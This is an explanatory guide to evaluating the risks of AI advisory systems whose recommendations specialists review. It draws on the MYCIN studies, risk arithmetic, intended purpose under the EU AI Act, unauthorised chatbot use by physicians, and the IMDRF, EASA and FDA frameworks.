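# How to evaluate the risks of an AI system whose recommendations are reviewed by specialists

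## Systems that advise, and the argument that review makes them safe

An advisory system is an AI system that makes recommendations, which a person may accept, change or reject. A hospital may use one to suggest a diagnosis or a dose, a bank to suggest whether to grant a loan, and an airline to suggest which engine part to replace. The reviewer is the specialist who sees the recommendation and makes the decision. AI agents, by contrast, carry out tasks themselves while people monitor them and take over in complex cases. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) calls this looser oversight "human-on-the-loop".

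Developers, buyers and regulators often treat the reviewer as a reason to class an advisory system as low-risk. US law includes a version of this reasoning. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, reports that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software that supports clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. One of them, which the law firm Covington reproduces in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the maker intends health professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The people who built the best-known medical advisory program of the 1970s had already designed it around the same idea.

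### MYCIN and the rule a physician could read

That program was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built to advise physicians on antibiotics for serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis. It was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge taken from human experts, mostly in the form of if-then rules. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) reports that the original version had 200 rules. By 1978 it had almost 500. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives a short example: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, the genus that includes one of the main causes of bacterial meningitis.

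The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that indicates how strongly the conditions support or count against the conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could establish the organism's identity, checked their conditions, and asked the physician for any missing facts. When two rules with positive factors *X* and *Y* supported the same conclusion, the program combined the factors as *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*), so 0.8 and 0.5 gave 0.9.

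A physician who read 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance would have misread it. The developers acknowledge in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that most of the factors combined how likely a conclusion was with how harmful it would be to miss it. The bacterium *Pseudomonas*, for instance, got extra weight in burned patients because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A later paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas that combined them.

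The developers expected physicians to judge the advice for themselves. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reprints their 1974 list of seven conditions that a consultation program would have to meet before physicians would accept it. One was that the program give enough information about its reasoning for the user to "decide whether to follow the recommendation". MYCIN met this condition with two commands. When a physician typed WHY in reply to a question, the program showed the rule that had prompted the question and separated the rule's established conditions from those still open. HOW traced a fact to its source, which might be another rule or an answer the physician had typed earlier.

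The explanations that physicians could read had gaps. Shortliffe prints a rule that excludes five drugs whenever the patient has meningitis, but the rule omits the medical reason, which is that those drugs pass poorly into the fluid around the brain. William Clancey, a member of the group, pressed this point, and *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls the missing information "support knowledge". The choice of drug was also harder to explain than the diagnosis, because the programmers had at first written that step as ordinary code with no rules to display. Still, any rule MYCIN displayed was one the program had actually run, so a specialist who found an error in the rule had found a fault in the system itself.

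### Ten cases of meningitis

The group tested the advice three times. In the first two studies, specialists approved of about 75 per cent of it, but they knew they were judging a computer program, and the developers suspected they were holding it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. No one knew what score a good human would get, either. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes how these doubts led to a blinded design.

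*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the third study, in which a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. Working from the same written summaries, MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment for every case. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

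They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent, the best of them scored 62.5 per cent, and the student scored 30 per cent. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the other prescribers failed to do so seven times in total, including three times by the student. The study had only ten cases, and MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so a fair reading is that its advice on hard cases was about as good as a specialist's.

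Leading specialists failed to win their peers' approval four times out of ten, so it is not always obvious which recommendations are wrong. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, four evaluators had chosen penicillin alone, as the program had, and the other four wanted to add a second drug. Nobody in the study made decisions based on MYCIN's advice, so the study could not show whether a physician would have noticed a dangerous recommendation.

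Nobody found out later either, because MYCIN never entered routine care. A consultation could take half an hour to an hour, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, and the physician had to type in laboratory results that other computers already held. The group turned to a successor, ONCOCIN, which suggested chemotherapy plans and went into limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Physicians there saw the plan on a screen and could accept or modify it, as users of most advisory systems can today.

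### From rules to fluent text

A current advisory system may be a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text piece by piece. In a common design, a search step retrieves passages that seem relevant, for example from a treatment guideline, a lending policy or a repair manual. The software gives the model these passages and the facts of the case, and the model writes a recommendation with reasons and citations. The model can handle questions that nobody wrote a rule for, and its recommendation often reads like a note from a well-informed colleague.

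In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) distinguishes AI systems from older medical instruments by what they give the clinician. A laboratory analyser supplies a figure for the clinician to interpret, whereas an AI system supplies an interpretation that goes straight into the clinician's deliberation. MYCIN already did this, but the relation between a system's explanation and the process that produced its advice has since changed.

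A language model's knowledge is spread across billions of numerical parameters, none of which corresponds to a statement such as "gram-negative and round suggests *Neisseria*". When the model writes out its reasons, that text is another output of the same network. It may describe what drove the recommendation, or it may be a plausible justification for an answer that arose in some other way. Suppose a model cites a guideline that supports the drug it recommends, but a stray phrase in the referral letter led to the recommendation. The reviewer can usefully check that the guideline contains the cited passage, but cannot tell from the model's explanation whether the passage influenced the choice, or whether a stray phrase in the next patient's letter will lead to a different recommendation.

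Good prose is also a poor guide to which parts of the answer to trust. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems as uneven in ability, strong on expert-level science questions but weaker on some tasks that look simpler, such as recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. An expert paragraph on the difficult point is decent evidence that the easy arithmetic underneath is right if a human colleague wrote it, but weaker evidence if a language model did.

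### The vocabulary of risk

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a system that recommends antibiotics. The system occasionally recommends penicillin for a patient whose allergy is recorded only in a scanned letter that the system does not read.

The wrong recommendation is a hazard, a potential source of harm, and the harm is the allergic reaction. Risk combines the severity of the reaction, which can range from a rash to death, with its probability. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 recommendations contain this mistake, and one in ten of the patients who then receive the drug has a serious reaction. If the hospital followed every recommendation, it would cause ten serious reactions per 10,000 recommendations.

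A safeguard is anything that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Review by a physician is one, and an allergy alarm in the pharmacy's computer would be another. If physicians stop 90 of the 100 mistakes, ten patients get the drug and one has a serious reaction. That one in 10,000 is the residual risk, the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. Formal risk management, as makers of medical devices practise it, builds on these same terms. The 90 per cent is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations after which the final decision is still right. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, twice as many patients are harmed.

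Reviewers can fail in two ways. A physician who prescribes the penicillin because the system recommended it makes a commission error, which means following wrong advice. If the patient's kidneys are failing and the physician leaves the dose unchanged because the system gave no warning, that is an omission error. Omission errors are easy to overlook in an assessment because there is no bad recommendation on file to count. Both errors occur in practice. In the studies Sánchez gathered, which were mostly small or non-randomized on this point, the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the system's suggestion was wrong, and also when the system missed a cancer. The underlying tendency to rely too much on automated output is called automation bias.

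### The argument in six premises

The usual argument for treating an advisory system as low-risk is that a specialist checks everything it recommends. This argument depends on six premises.

1. The system is in use for the purpose, and by the people, that the assessment covered.
2. The specialist, not the system, makes the decision.
3. The specialist stops most wrong recommendations.
4. The specialist's errors are independent of the system's.
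5. An error is visible in what the specialist sees.
6. Review stays as good as it was when someone tested it.

Therefore the system is much less risky than the same system acting alone.

A defender can make a good case for each of these. An organisation controls what its system is used for and who uses it. For example, a hospital that buys a dosing tool for its pharmacists can train them and give nobody else a login. The physician makes the decision and signs the prescription. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that physicians need explanations because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do, and so have to understand the advice they act on. This responsibility also gives them a strong motive to examine each decision properly.

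Specialists are also equipped to catch errors, because they have trained for years on the decisions at issue and checking a proposal is often easier than devising one. A pharmacist can see that a dose is ten times too high without knowing the best antibiotic for a rare infection. The specialist usually has more information than the system had, with access to the patient, the full record and now often the retrieved sources. Asking the patient about allergies, for example, may reveal an error that the system could not detect from its inputs.

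Independence carries much of the weight. People and programs seem to fail for different reasons. A physician gets tired, or does not think of a rare disease; Yu and colleagues noted that MYCIN, once it had a rule for a rare disease, never forgot it. Programs, for their part, go wrong when the incoming data change or when they have learned a misleading shortcut, and Sánchez, in a conceptual comparison of the two, concludes that they fail in different ways. If that is right, the arithmetic is very favourable. The chance that wrong advice becomes a wrong decision is

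P(system wrong) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the system is wrong).

Independence means that the reviewer is no more or less likely to fail on a case when the system has failed on it. An assessor can then use the baseline, the rate at which specialists err on such cases without the system, as the second factor. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and specialists err in 10 per cent, wrong advice gets through in 0.5 per cent of cases, a tenth of the rate without review, with no improvement to the system itself.

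Review could stay effective over time because licensing, audits, continuing education and the threat of lawsuits help keep specialists competent, as they did long before AI. A reviewer who works with one system for a year may even get better at reviewing it by learning where it tends to go wrong.

There is also good evidence that specialists and AI can work well together. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to different ways of reading their mammograms, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. The trial compared AI-supported reading with specialists working without AI, while the six premises lead to a comparison with the system working without specialists. Still, a defender can fairly cite the trial as proof that combining the two need not bring out the weaknesses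 of either.

Finally, the argument does not need the system or the reviewer to be flawless, and physicians seem never to have asked for a flawless system. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians, more than half of whom had signed up for a course on medical computing and so were probably keener than most. On a scale from −2 to +2, the demand that a system never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, while the demand that it be able to explain its decisions to the physician scored highest, at 1.42.

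## Intended purpose, and use outside it

Every figure in a risk assessment comes from a particular use of the system. If a hospital finds that its antibiotic system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and that physicians stop 90 per cent of the mistakes, both figures apply to the patients, physicians and working conditions in that test. The argument from specialist review therefore depends on daily use having the same purpose and the same kind of user as the use the assessor examined.

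The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the provider, which is roughly the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", together with the context and conditions of that use. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or foreseeable interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not be reckless. For example, a physician who asks an adult dosing tool about a ten-year-old because the ward has no other tool is misusing it in this sense.

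### What a statement of purpose has to fix

Nobody can test a system whose stated purpose is to "support clinicians in choosing the right treatment". A usable statement fixes at least six things. For the hospital's antibiotic system, they might look like this:

| Item | Example | What it settles for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend a first antibiotic and dose for a suspected blood infection | Which errors count |
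| Users | Hospital physicians who have examined the patient | Whose catch rate to measure |
| Population | Inpatients aged 18 or over who are not pregnant | Which cases belong in the test |
| Inputs | Coded allergy list, laboratory results, weight; no scanned documents | What the reviewer must check elsewhere |
| Time available | At least five minutes before the physician prescribes | How much checking the test may allow |
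| Excluded uses | Children; decisions to stop treatment; use by patients | Which boundaries need a safeguard |

Statements of purpose often omit which inputs the system uses and how much time reviewers will have. A physician who knows that an antibiotic recommendation system ignores scanned letters has a reason to check them for a penicillin allergy. That takes a few minutes, so a test that allows five minutes per case will overstate the share of errors that physicians catch on a ward where they have thirty seconds. The exclusions should name the unintended uses that people are likely to try, rather than unlikely ones such as treating animals.

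### How the European Commission reads a purpose

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and that classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose. A provider therefore has a reason to state a narrow purpose while advertising the system for wider use. Under paragraphs 10 to 14 of the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes about the system, including the instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documentation. If these materials offer the system for almost any task or setting and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. This applies especially where the system is capable of such uses and people can be expected to try them. A ban in the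 terms of service does not exclude a use from the intended purpose if the provider's examples or sales material promote it.

The provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise. Under Article 25(1), another organisation, such as a distributor, hospital or bank, can become subject to the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that human involvement cannot by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because it does not change the intended purpose.

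The guidelines are not binding, and in early December 2026 they were still a draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note from early in the consultation, found no formal timetable for adoption. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide from late July, reports that the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

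### An adult tool and a young patient

Using a system outside its intended purpose can increase its errors and make reviewers less likely to catch them. For example, a newborn's heart commonly beats more than 120 times a minute, which would call for investigation in a resting adult. A system trained on adult records can mistake such normal values for illness, and it can recommend an adult dose that would poison an infant. A paediatrician would probably notice these errors, but a physician who mostly treats adults might not, because their experience, like the system's training data, comes mainly from adults.

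The effect on the total can be large even when such use is rare. Let *q* be the share of use outside the purpose, *e* and *c* the error rate and catch rate inside it, and *e*′ and *c*′ the same rates outside it. The share of recommendations in which wrong advice becomes a wrong decision is

(1 − *q*) × *e* × (1 − *c*) + *q* × *e*′ × (1 − *c*′).

In the hospital's assessment, the system made 100 mistakes in 10,000 recommendations, and physicians caught 90 of them. Suppose that in daily use 1,000 of every 10,000 recommendations concern children, that the system is wrong in 3 per cent of those, and that physicians catch only half of these mistakes. At the assessment's rates, the 9,000 recommendations for adults would contain 90 mistakes, and physicians would miss nine. The 1,000 for children would contain 30, and physicians would miss 15. Physicians would miss 24 mistakes in total instead of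 the expected ten, and more than half of them would be in the tenth of recommendations that concern children.

*Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* evaluates general-purpose models that read children's electrocardiograms. It recommends that such tools, if clinicians use them at all, remain an adjunct under active clinician oversight. This advice is sensible for clinicians who could read the electrocardiogram unaided, but it offers little protection when clinicians use the model because they lack that skill.

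### Trainees and patients

Trainees are easy to overlook because they work on the same wards as the specialists and have valid logins. An assessor who measured the catch rate with specialists cannot assume that it holds for trainees. In the blinded MYCIN study, evaluators approved the medical student's prescriptions far less often than the faculty's, although the study included only one student and measured prescribing rather than reviewing. Still, someone who often chooses the wrong drug unaided is unlikely to be good at noticing when the system recommends a wrong one.

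When patients use the system themselves, no specialist reviews its recommendations. This can happen by accident, for instance if a hospital's patient portal displays a recommendation before a physician has seen it. The argument from review then doesn't apply, however well the system performs with physicians. The assessor has to treat patient use as a separate system and assume a catch rate close to zero, unless a test with patients shows otherwise.

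### A second opinion that becomes the first

A system's purpose can change even when the user, the patient and the software stay the same. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with general practice trainees in Germany, participants typically worked out their own diagnosis first and then used a language model to check it. One participant described taking inspiration from the model without letting it persuade them.

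A physician who settles on a diagnosis before reading the model's answer will notice when the two differ, which is a warning that one of them may be wrong. If the physician reads the model's answer first, they may never form a separate view to compare it with.

Even when the approved documents describe a system as a second opinion, physicians can start consulting it before they assess the case themselves, without anybody deciding on the change. For example, a physician on a busy afternoon opens the system first for a routine case, gets a correct recommendation, and finishes the consultation five minutes sooner. The same happens with the next routine case, and after a year new colleagues learn to open the system first because everyone around them does.

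Use widens gradually in other fields too. Banks use models to calculate the total risk of a loan portfolio. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, such models typically fall outside the high-risk class as long as the bank does not intend the same system to judge individual borrowers. A loan officer who starts looking up individual applicants' figures in the portfolio model, at first only to settle close calls, is moving it into the high-risk class.

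Good early results are weak evidence that it is safe to extend a system's use beyond its intended purpose. The first cases outside that purpose usually resemble the cases within it, so the system handles them well, and people take this as a reason to extend its use further. The mistakes that reviewers miss may not be discovered for months, if ever.

### The general chatbot in the consulting room

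A hospital can restrict the tools it buys, but it has much less control over a physician's own phone. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) analysed free-text answers collected between December 2023 and January 2024 from 357 physicians who used AI at work. They had not set out to study unauthorised tools, but during a first round of coding they found that physicians were describing AI tools their employers had neither bought nor approved, so they restarted the coding with this in mind.

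Physicians mostly used ChatGPT, on personal accounts and private devices. They used it for paperwork and to keep up with research, but they also consulted it as they would a colleague, about rare cases and lists of possible diagnoses. European rules on medical devices require software intended for diagnosis or treatment to undergo a conformity assessment, a formal check before use, and ChatGPT had not gone through one. Petersson and colleagues recruited only physicians who already used AI, so their study can show what physicians used the unauthorised tools for but not how common the tools were.

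Two other surveys measured the use of general chatbots in clinical work. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, 28 of 111 respondents (25 per cent) used ChatGPT to support clinical decisions. Respondents with less than five years' experience were more likely than their seniors to use it for work in general (85 per cent compared with 61 per cent), but about a quarter of each group used it for clinical decisions. The free version was the most common, and six respondents did not know which version they had. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, 79 of 217 genetic counsellors and students (36 per cent) used general chatbots in clinical work, though mainly for composing text and for medical education, which carry less risk than treatment decisions. People who answer a survey about chatbots are probably keener on them than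 their colleagues, so both figures may be too high for the professions as a whole. Even if the true rates were a quarter of those reported, the use would be too common for an assessor to ignore.

Language models do little to prevent use outside their intended purpose. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular general-purpose models could be induced to give the kind of decision support that US rules reserve for authorised medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration had authorised no language model for that purpose, yet both models readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios. The study predates the current models and measured what a model will produce on request, not how often clinicians make such requests. Still, it is good evidence that a provider cannot count on the lack of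 an authorisation, or a statement of intended use, to prevent such use. A provider that relies on the model to refuse these requests has to test whether it does.

The clinician has to judge whether the tool suits the question, which *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* describes as deciding whether a model has evidence of safety and effectiveness for the problem at hand. The same article cites earlier findings that clinicians are generally accurate at recognising problems at or beyond the limits of their own expertise. This suggests they will seek help when they need it. But if physicians consult a chatbot mostly on cases they find hard, they will mostly be using it where they are least able to check its answers.

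### Stated purpose or foreseeable use

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much responsibility a provider should bear for uses like these. DLA Piper argues that because a general-purpose tool has many possible uses, the person who chooses a specific one defines the tool's purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. A practical argument for this view is that a provider cannot validate a tool for every possible use, while a hospital knows its patients, its staff and the decision at issue.

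The textbook comparison weakens once a system answers questions about a particular patient. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from sources of general health information to tools that may influence a clinical decision and so come under the rules for medical devices. Providers state that their general models are not for such decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them that way. Disclaimers have also become rarer. EMARKETER, a market research firm, describes a study in which 26 per cent of model answers to medical queries carried a disclaimer in 2022 and 1 per cent did in 2025. The researchers did not count simple advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the drop does not mean that the models stopped giving it.

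Others would judge a system by what it does. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, argue that regulators should treat chatbots that behave like therapists as medical devices. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, go further in the case of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, and regard much of what a provider might call misuse as normal use of the product. They argue that diagnosis from symptoms is already part of the service's intended use, and that it has no real safeguards against other uses that are likely on a large scale.

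The Commission's draft lies between these positions. It keeps the principle that foreseeable misuse is outside the intended purpose, but a provider that markets a system broadly and excludes no uses cannot rely on it. DLA Piper reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed general-purpose systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it may be hard to rebut.

Suppose a bank's staff use a general assistant to judge whether applicants can repay a loan, which is one of the Act's high-risk uses. If every document from the vendor clearly excludes credit decisions, the bank has changed the purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The vendor, as the original provider, would normally have to cooperate, but Secure Privacy points out that this obligation does not apply when the vendor has clearly ruled out such a change, so the bank may have to do the work without help. If the vendor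 instead advertises the assistant for "every decision in your bank" and hides the exclusion in its terms of service, the Commission would count credit decisions as part of the original purpose. The bank could then argue that it did not change the purpose, so the duties stay with the vendor. How the two rules fit together is not settled, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

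The Commission's compromise is reasonable, because the vendor controls the advertising and the bank controls the use. But the law mainly determines who has to pay for the tests. A foreseeable use can harm a borrower or a patient whoever is liable for it, so an assessor should include it in the risk estimate without waiting for the legal question to be settled.

### Block, test or monitor

For each boundary in the statement of purpose, the assessor has to decide what should happen when somebody crosses it. Blocking works best when the software can detect the crossing from data it already has. The antibiotic system can check the date of birth and block advice for anyone under 18, and it should also block advice when the date is missing. Login rights can prevent patients from using the system.

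Blocking use outside the stated purpose can also create risks. If the emergency department regularly treats teenagers, a physician who gets a refusal may turn from a tool the hospital knows something about to a chatbot it has never assessed. When the need is frequent, the hospital should test the system on those patients and either extend the stated purpose or offer a better tool. Trainees need to learn the work, so rather than block them, it makes more sense to measure their catch rate separately and require a specialist's signature if it is low.

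Gradual changes in use are harder to block. The software can withhold its recommendation until the physician enters a provisional choice, so that the recommendation remains a second opinion. This works only as long as physicians take the step seriously, and a hurried physician can type any drug name to get past the screen. The hospital therefore has to monitor use, for example by checking how often the provisional entry is a real attempt, and set a threshold in advance for reassessing the system.

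The hospital has few of these options for private chatbots. It can block them on its own network but not on a personal phone, and it has no logs to monitor. Petersson and colleagues conclude that prohibition alone is not enough, because physicians use these tools to fill real gaps in the systems their employers provide. An approved tool that fills the same gap would probably reduce private use, and an anonymous survey could estimate how much remains. The assessor has no measured catch rate for the remaining private use and should not apply the approved system's rate to it.

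## How far a recommendation settles the decision

The second premise of the argument from review is that the specialist, not the system, makes the decision. Formally, this is almost always true. A physician signs the prescription, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. But a signature only identifies who is responsible. By the time the specialist signs, the system's recommendation may have left much of the decision open or almost none of it.

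How the hospital sets up its antibiotic system determines how much of the decision is left to the physician. The system might only supply facts, such as laboratory results, recorded allergies and the resistance of local bacteria. The physician then has to think of the possible drugs and choose among them. Wrong or missing facts can still mislead the physician, but they don't come with a suggested drug. If the system ranks five drugs, the physician starts at the top of the list and may never think of a sixth. If it names one drug and dose, the physician only has to accept or reject it, and rejecting it takes more work because the physician then has to choose an alternative.

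In another arrangement, the system scans every inpatient's results and alerts a physician only when it finds signs of a blood infection. Although it recommends no treatment, it determines which patients a physician will consider treating. If it sends no alert, the patient goes untreated for infection without any specialist having made that decision.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, grades software by its autonomy in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). Software is non-autonomous if a user considers its output while making the decision, and autonomous if the output affects care without any user stepping in. "Conditionally autonomous" software operates without the user only in some cases. The document's example is a program that filters out normal findings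 and passes the abnormal ones to a clinician. A hospital may well describe such a program as an aid to its radiologists, but that is true only for the scans they read.

### Cases that nobody opens

Suppose a radiology department runs 10,000 chest X-rays through a program of this kind. The program clears 7,000 as normal, and radiologists read the other 3,000, each with a suggested finding. The suggestion is wrong 20 times and the radiologists correct it 18 times, a catch rate of 90 per cent. But the program also clears five X-rays that show a tumour, and the radiologists can't catch these errors because they never read those X-rays. With these errors included, the catch rate is 18 out of 25, or 72 per cent, and seven errors reach patients instead of two.

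If *h* is the share of the system's errors that fall in cases nobody sees, and *c* is the catch rate in the cases people do see, the overall catch rate is

(1 − *h*) × *c*.

Here *h* is 0.2, so even perfect radiologists could not bring the overall rate above 80 per cent. A test that draws its cases from the radiologists' worklist will give a rate of 90 per cent and won't reveal the problem. Somebody has to read a sample of the cleared X-rays to find it.

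A ranking can settle decisions when there are more cases than people can handle. Suppose a public authority receives 1,000 applications for hardship payments each month and has the staff and budget for 300. Software ranks the applications by urgency, and officials work down the list until the money runs out. An official approves every payment and the software never recommends a refusal, but the ranking still settles the outcome for the 700 applicants at the bottom. If the software misreads an applicant's income and ranks the application 600th instead of 250th, no official will see the mistake.

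The order in which a system ranks cases can matter even when specialists review all of them. If the software puts an urgent brain scan near the end of the queue, a radiologist may read it correctly but four hours late, which does not correct the software's error. An assessor therefore has to find out what happens to the cases that the system scores low, as well as those that reach a specialist.

### The regulators' table

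An earlier framework, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), sorts medical software into four categories, from I (low impact) to IV (very high impact), based on the weight of the software's advice and the seriousness of the patient's condition.

| Patient's condition | Information that informs care | Information that drives care | Information that treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | I | I | II |
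| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Information that "treats or diagnoses" leads to immediate or near-term action. Information that "drives" management helps with a treatment or diagnosis, or guides the next step. Information that "informs" sets out options or gathers relevant facts without triggering near-term action. A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. It is serious when the same accuracy matters but there is normally more time.

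The antibiotic system falls fairly clearly in category III. A blood infection can kill, so the condition is critical. The system supports the physician's treatment by recommending a drug and dose but doesn't deliver the treatment, which puts it in the middle column. If it controlled an infusion pump, it would move to category IV.

For skin cancer, IMDRF puts programs in different categories depending on how far their output settles the decision. A program that analyses the structure of a skin lesion and determines whether it is malignant is in category IV. A program that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what the clinician already knows, is in category III.

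Which column applies depends on the intended use, which the manufacturer writes. The maker of the antibiotic system could describe it as informing physicians of their options and so claim category II. But a physician treating a blood infection will act on a list of options within minutes, and the forum's definition of "inform" excludes advice that triggers action so soon. An assessor should choose the column by what the user does next, regardless of how the manufacturer describes the system.

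The table in the 2014 framework doesn't suit triage well. It lists triage under "drive", one column below diagnosis, which makes sense for a program that changes the order in which clinicians see patients. But a program that clears X-rays nobody will read in effect diagnoses those patients as healthy, so it belongs in the diagnosis column. The forum's 2025 supplement to the table helps because manufacturers using it describe the software's autonomy separately.

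In the framework's definition of a serious condition, IMDRF also assumes that users who are not pressed for time can detect erroneous recommendations. These users have the opportunity to do so, but whether they take it has to be measured. In its stricter 2025 document, IMDRF advises categorising software by its risk before any safeguards are counted, not by its residual risk. It also reports that experts have no agreed way to estimate the probability of a software failure, and suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the rest of the chain of events from there. Under this approach, a hospital cannot lower a system's category by pointing to the physician who reviews its recommendations. The physician's review is considered later as a safeguard, and its effect has to be established.

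### Who decides and who acts in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how the person and the machine divide the work. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, sets out four levels. EASA's March 2024 concept paper subdivides the upper three.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | The AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | A person |
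| 1: assistance (1A augments the person, 1B helps select decisions and actions) | A person, with support from the AI | A person |
| 2: teaming (2A cooperation, 2B collaboration) | A person, or the AI under the person's direction | The AI can act, and the person can override it at any time |
| 3: advanced automation (3A with a person as safeguard, 3B unsupervised) | The AI | The AI |

Nearly every advisory system falls under level 1, because a person both decides and acts. A tool that recommends which engine part to replace is at level 1B whether the engineer follows its advice half the time or always. The levels help distinguish systems that advise from systems that act, but they do not measure how much of the decision the advice leaves to the person.

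EASA also proposes that a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that people can rely on it, if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Few advisory systems in daily use will fully meet the verification condition, because much of the economic value of advice comes from not having to check everything. Suppose a tool sorts 2,000 inspection photographs and an engineer examines the 100 that it flags. The engineer has verified the flags but not the tool's judgement that the other 1,900 parts are sound. Verifying that would mean looking at the other 1,900 photographs too, and then the tool would save very little work.

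The agency writes that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Its 2024 paper also excluded machine learning, for the time being, from the most safety-critical software, even at level 1, where a person makes every decision.

### The American test: can a professional review the basis?

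US law gives the reviewer much more weight. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration reissued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency reads the 21st Century Cures Act's four criteria for exempt software:

1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
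2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to enable the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Under the first criterion, a program that reads X-rays remains a device however carefully radiologists check its output. For software that works from text and ordinary test results, the third and fourth criteria cause most of the difficulty.

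The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that gives a professional a list of options, such as treatments, whether or not they are ranked by priority. Software that gives one specific output or directive does not qualify. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the maker would have to add inappropriate ones to meet this criterion. The agency therefore says it does not intend to enforce the device rules in that case, provided the software meets all the other criteria. This policy is called enforcement discretion, and the software is still legally a device.

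The guidance illustrates the boundary with pairs of nearly identical products:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA keeps the product under oversight | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts it for the next 24 hours | Time |
| Recommends one approved antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
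| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | Time |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings | Input |

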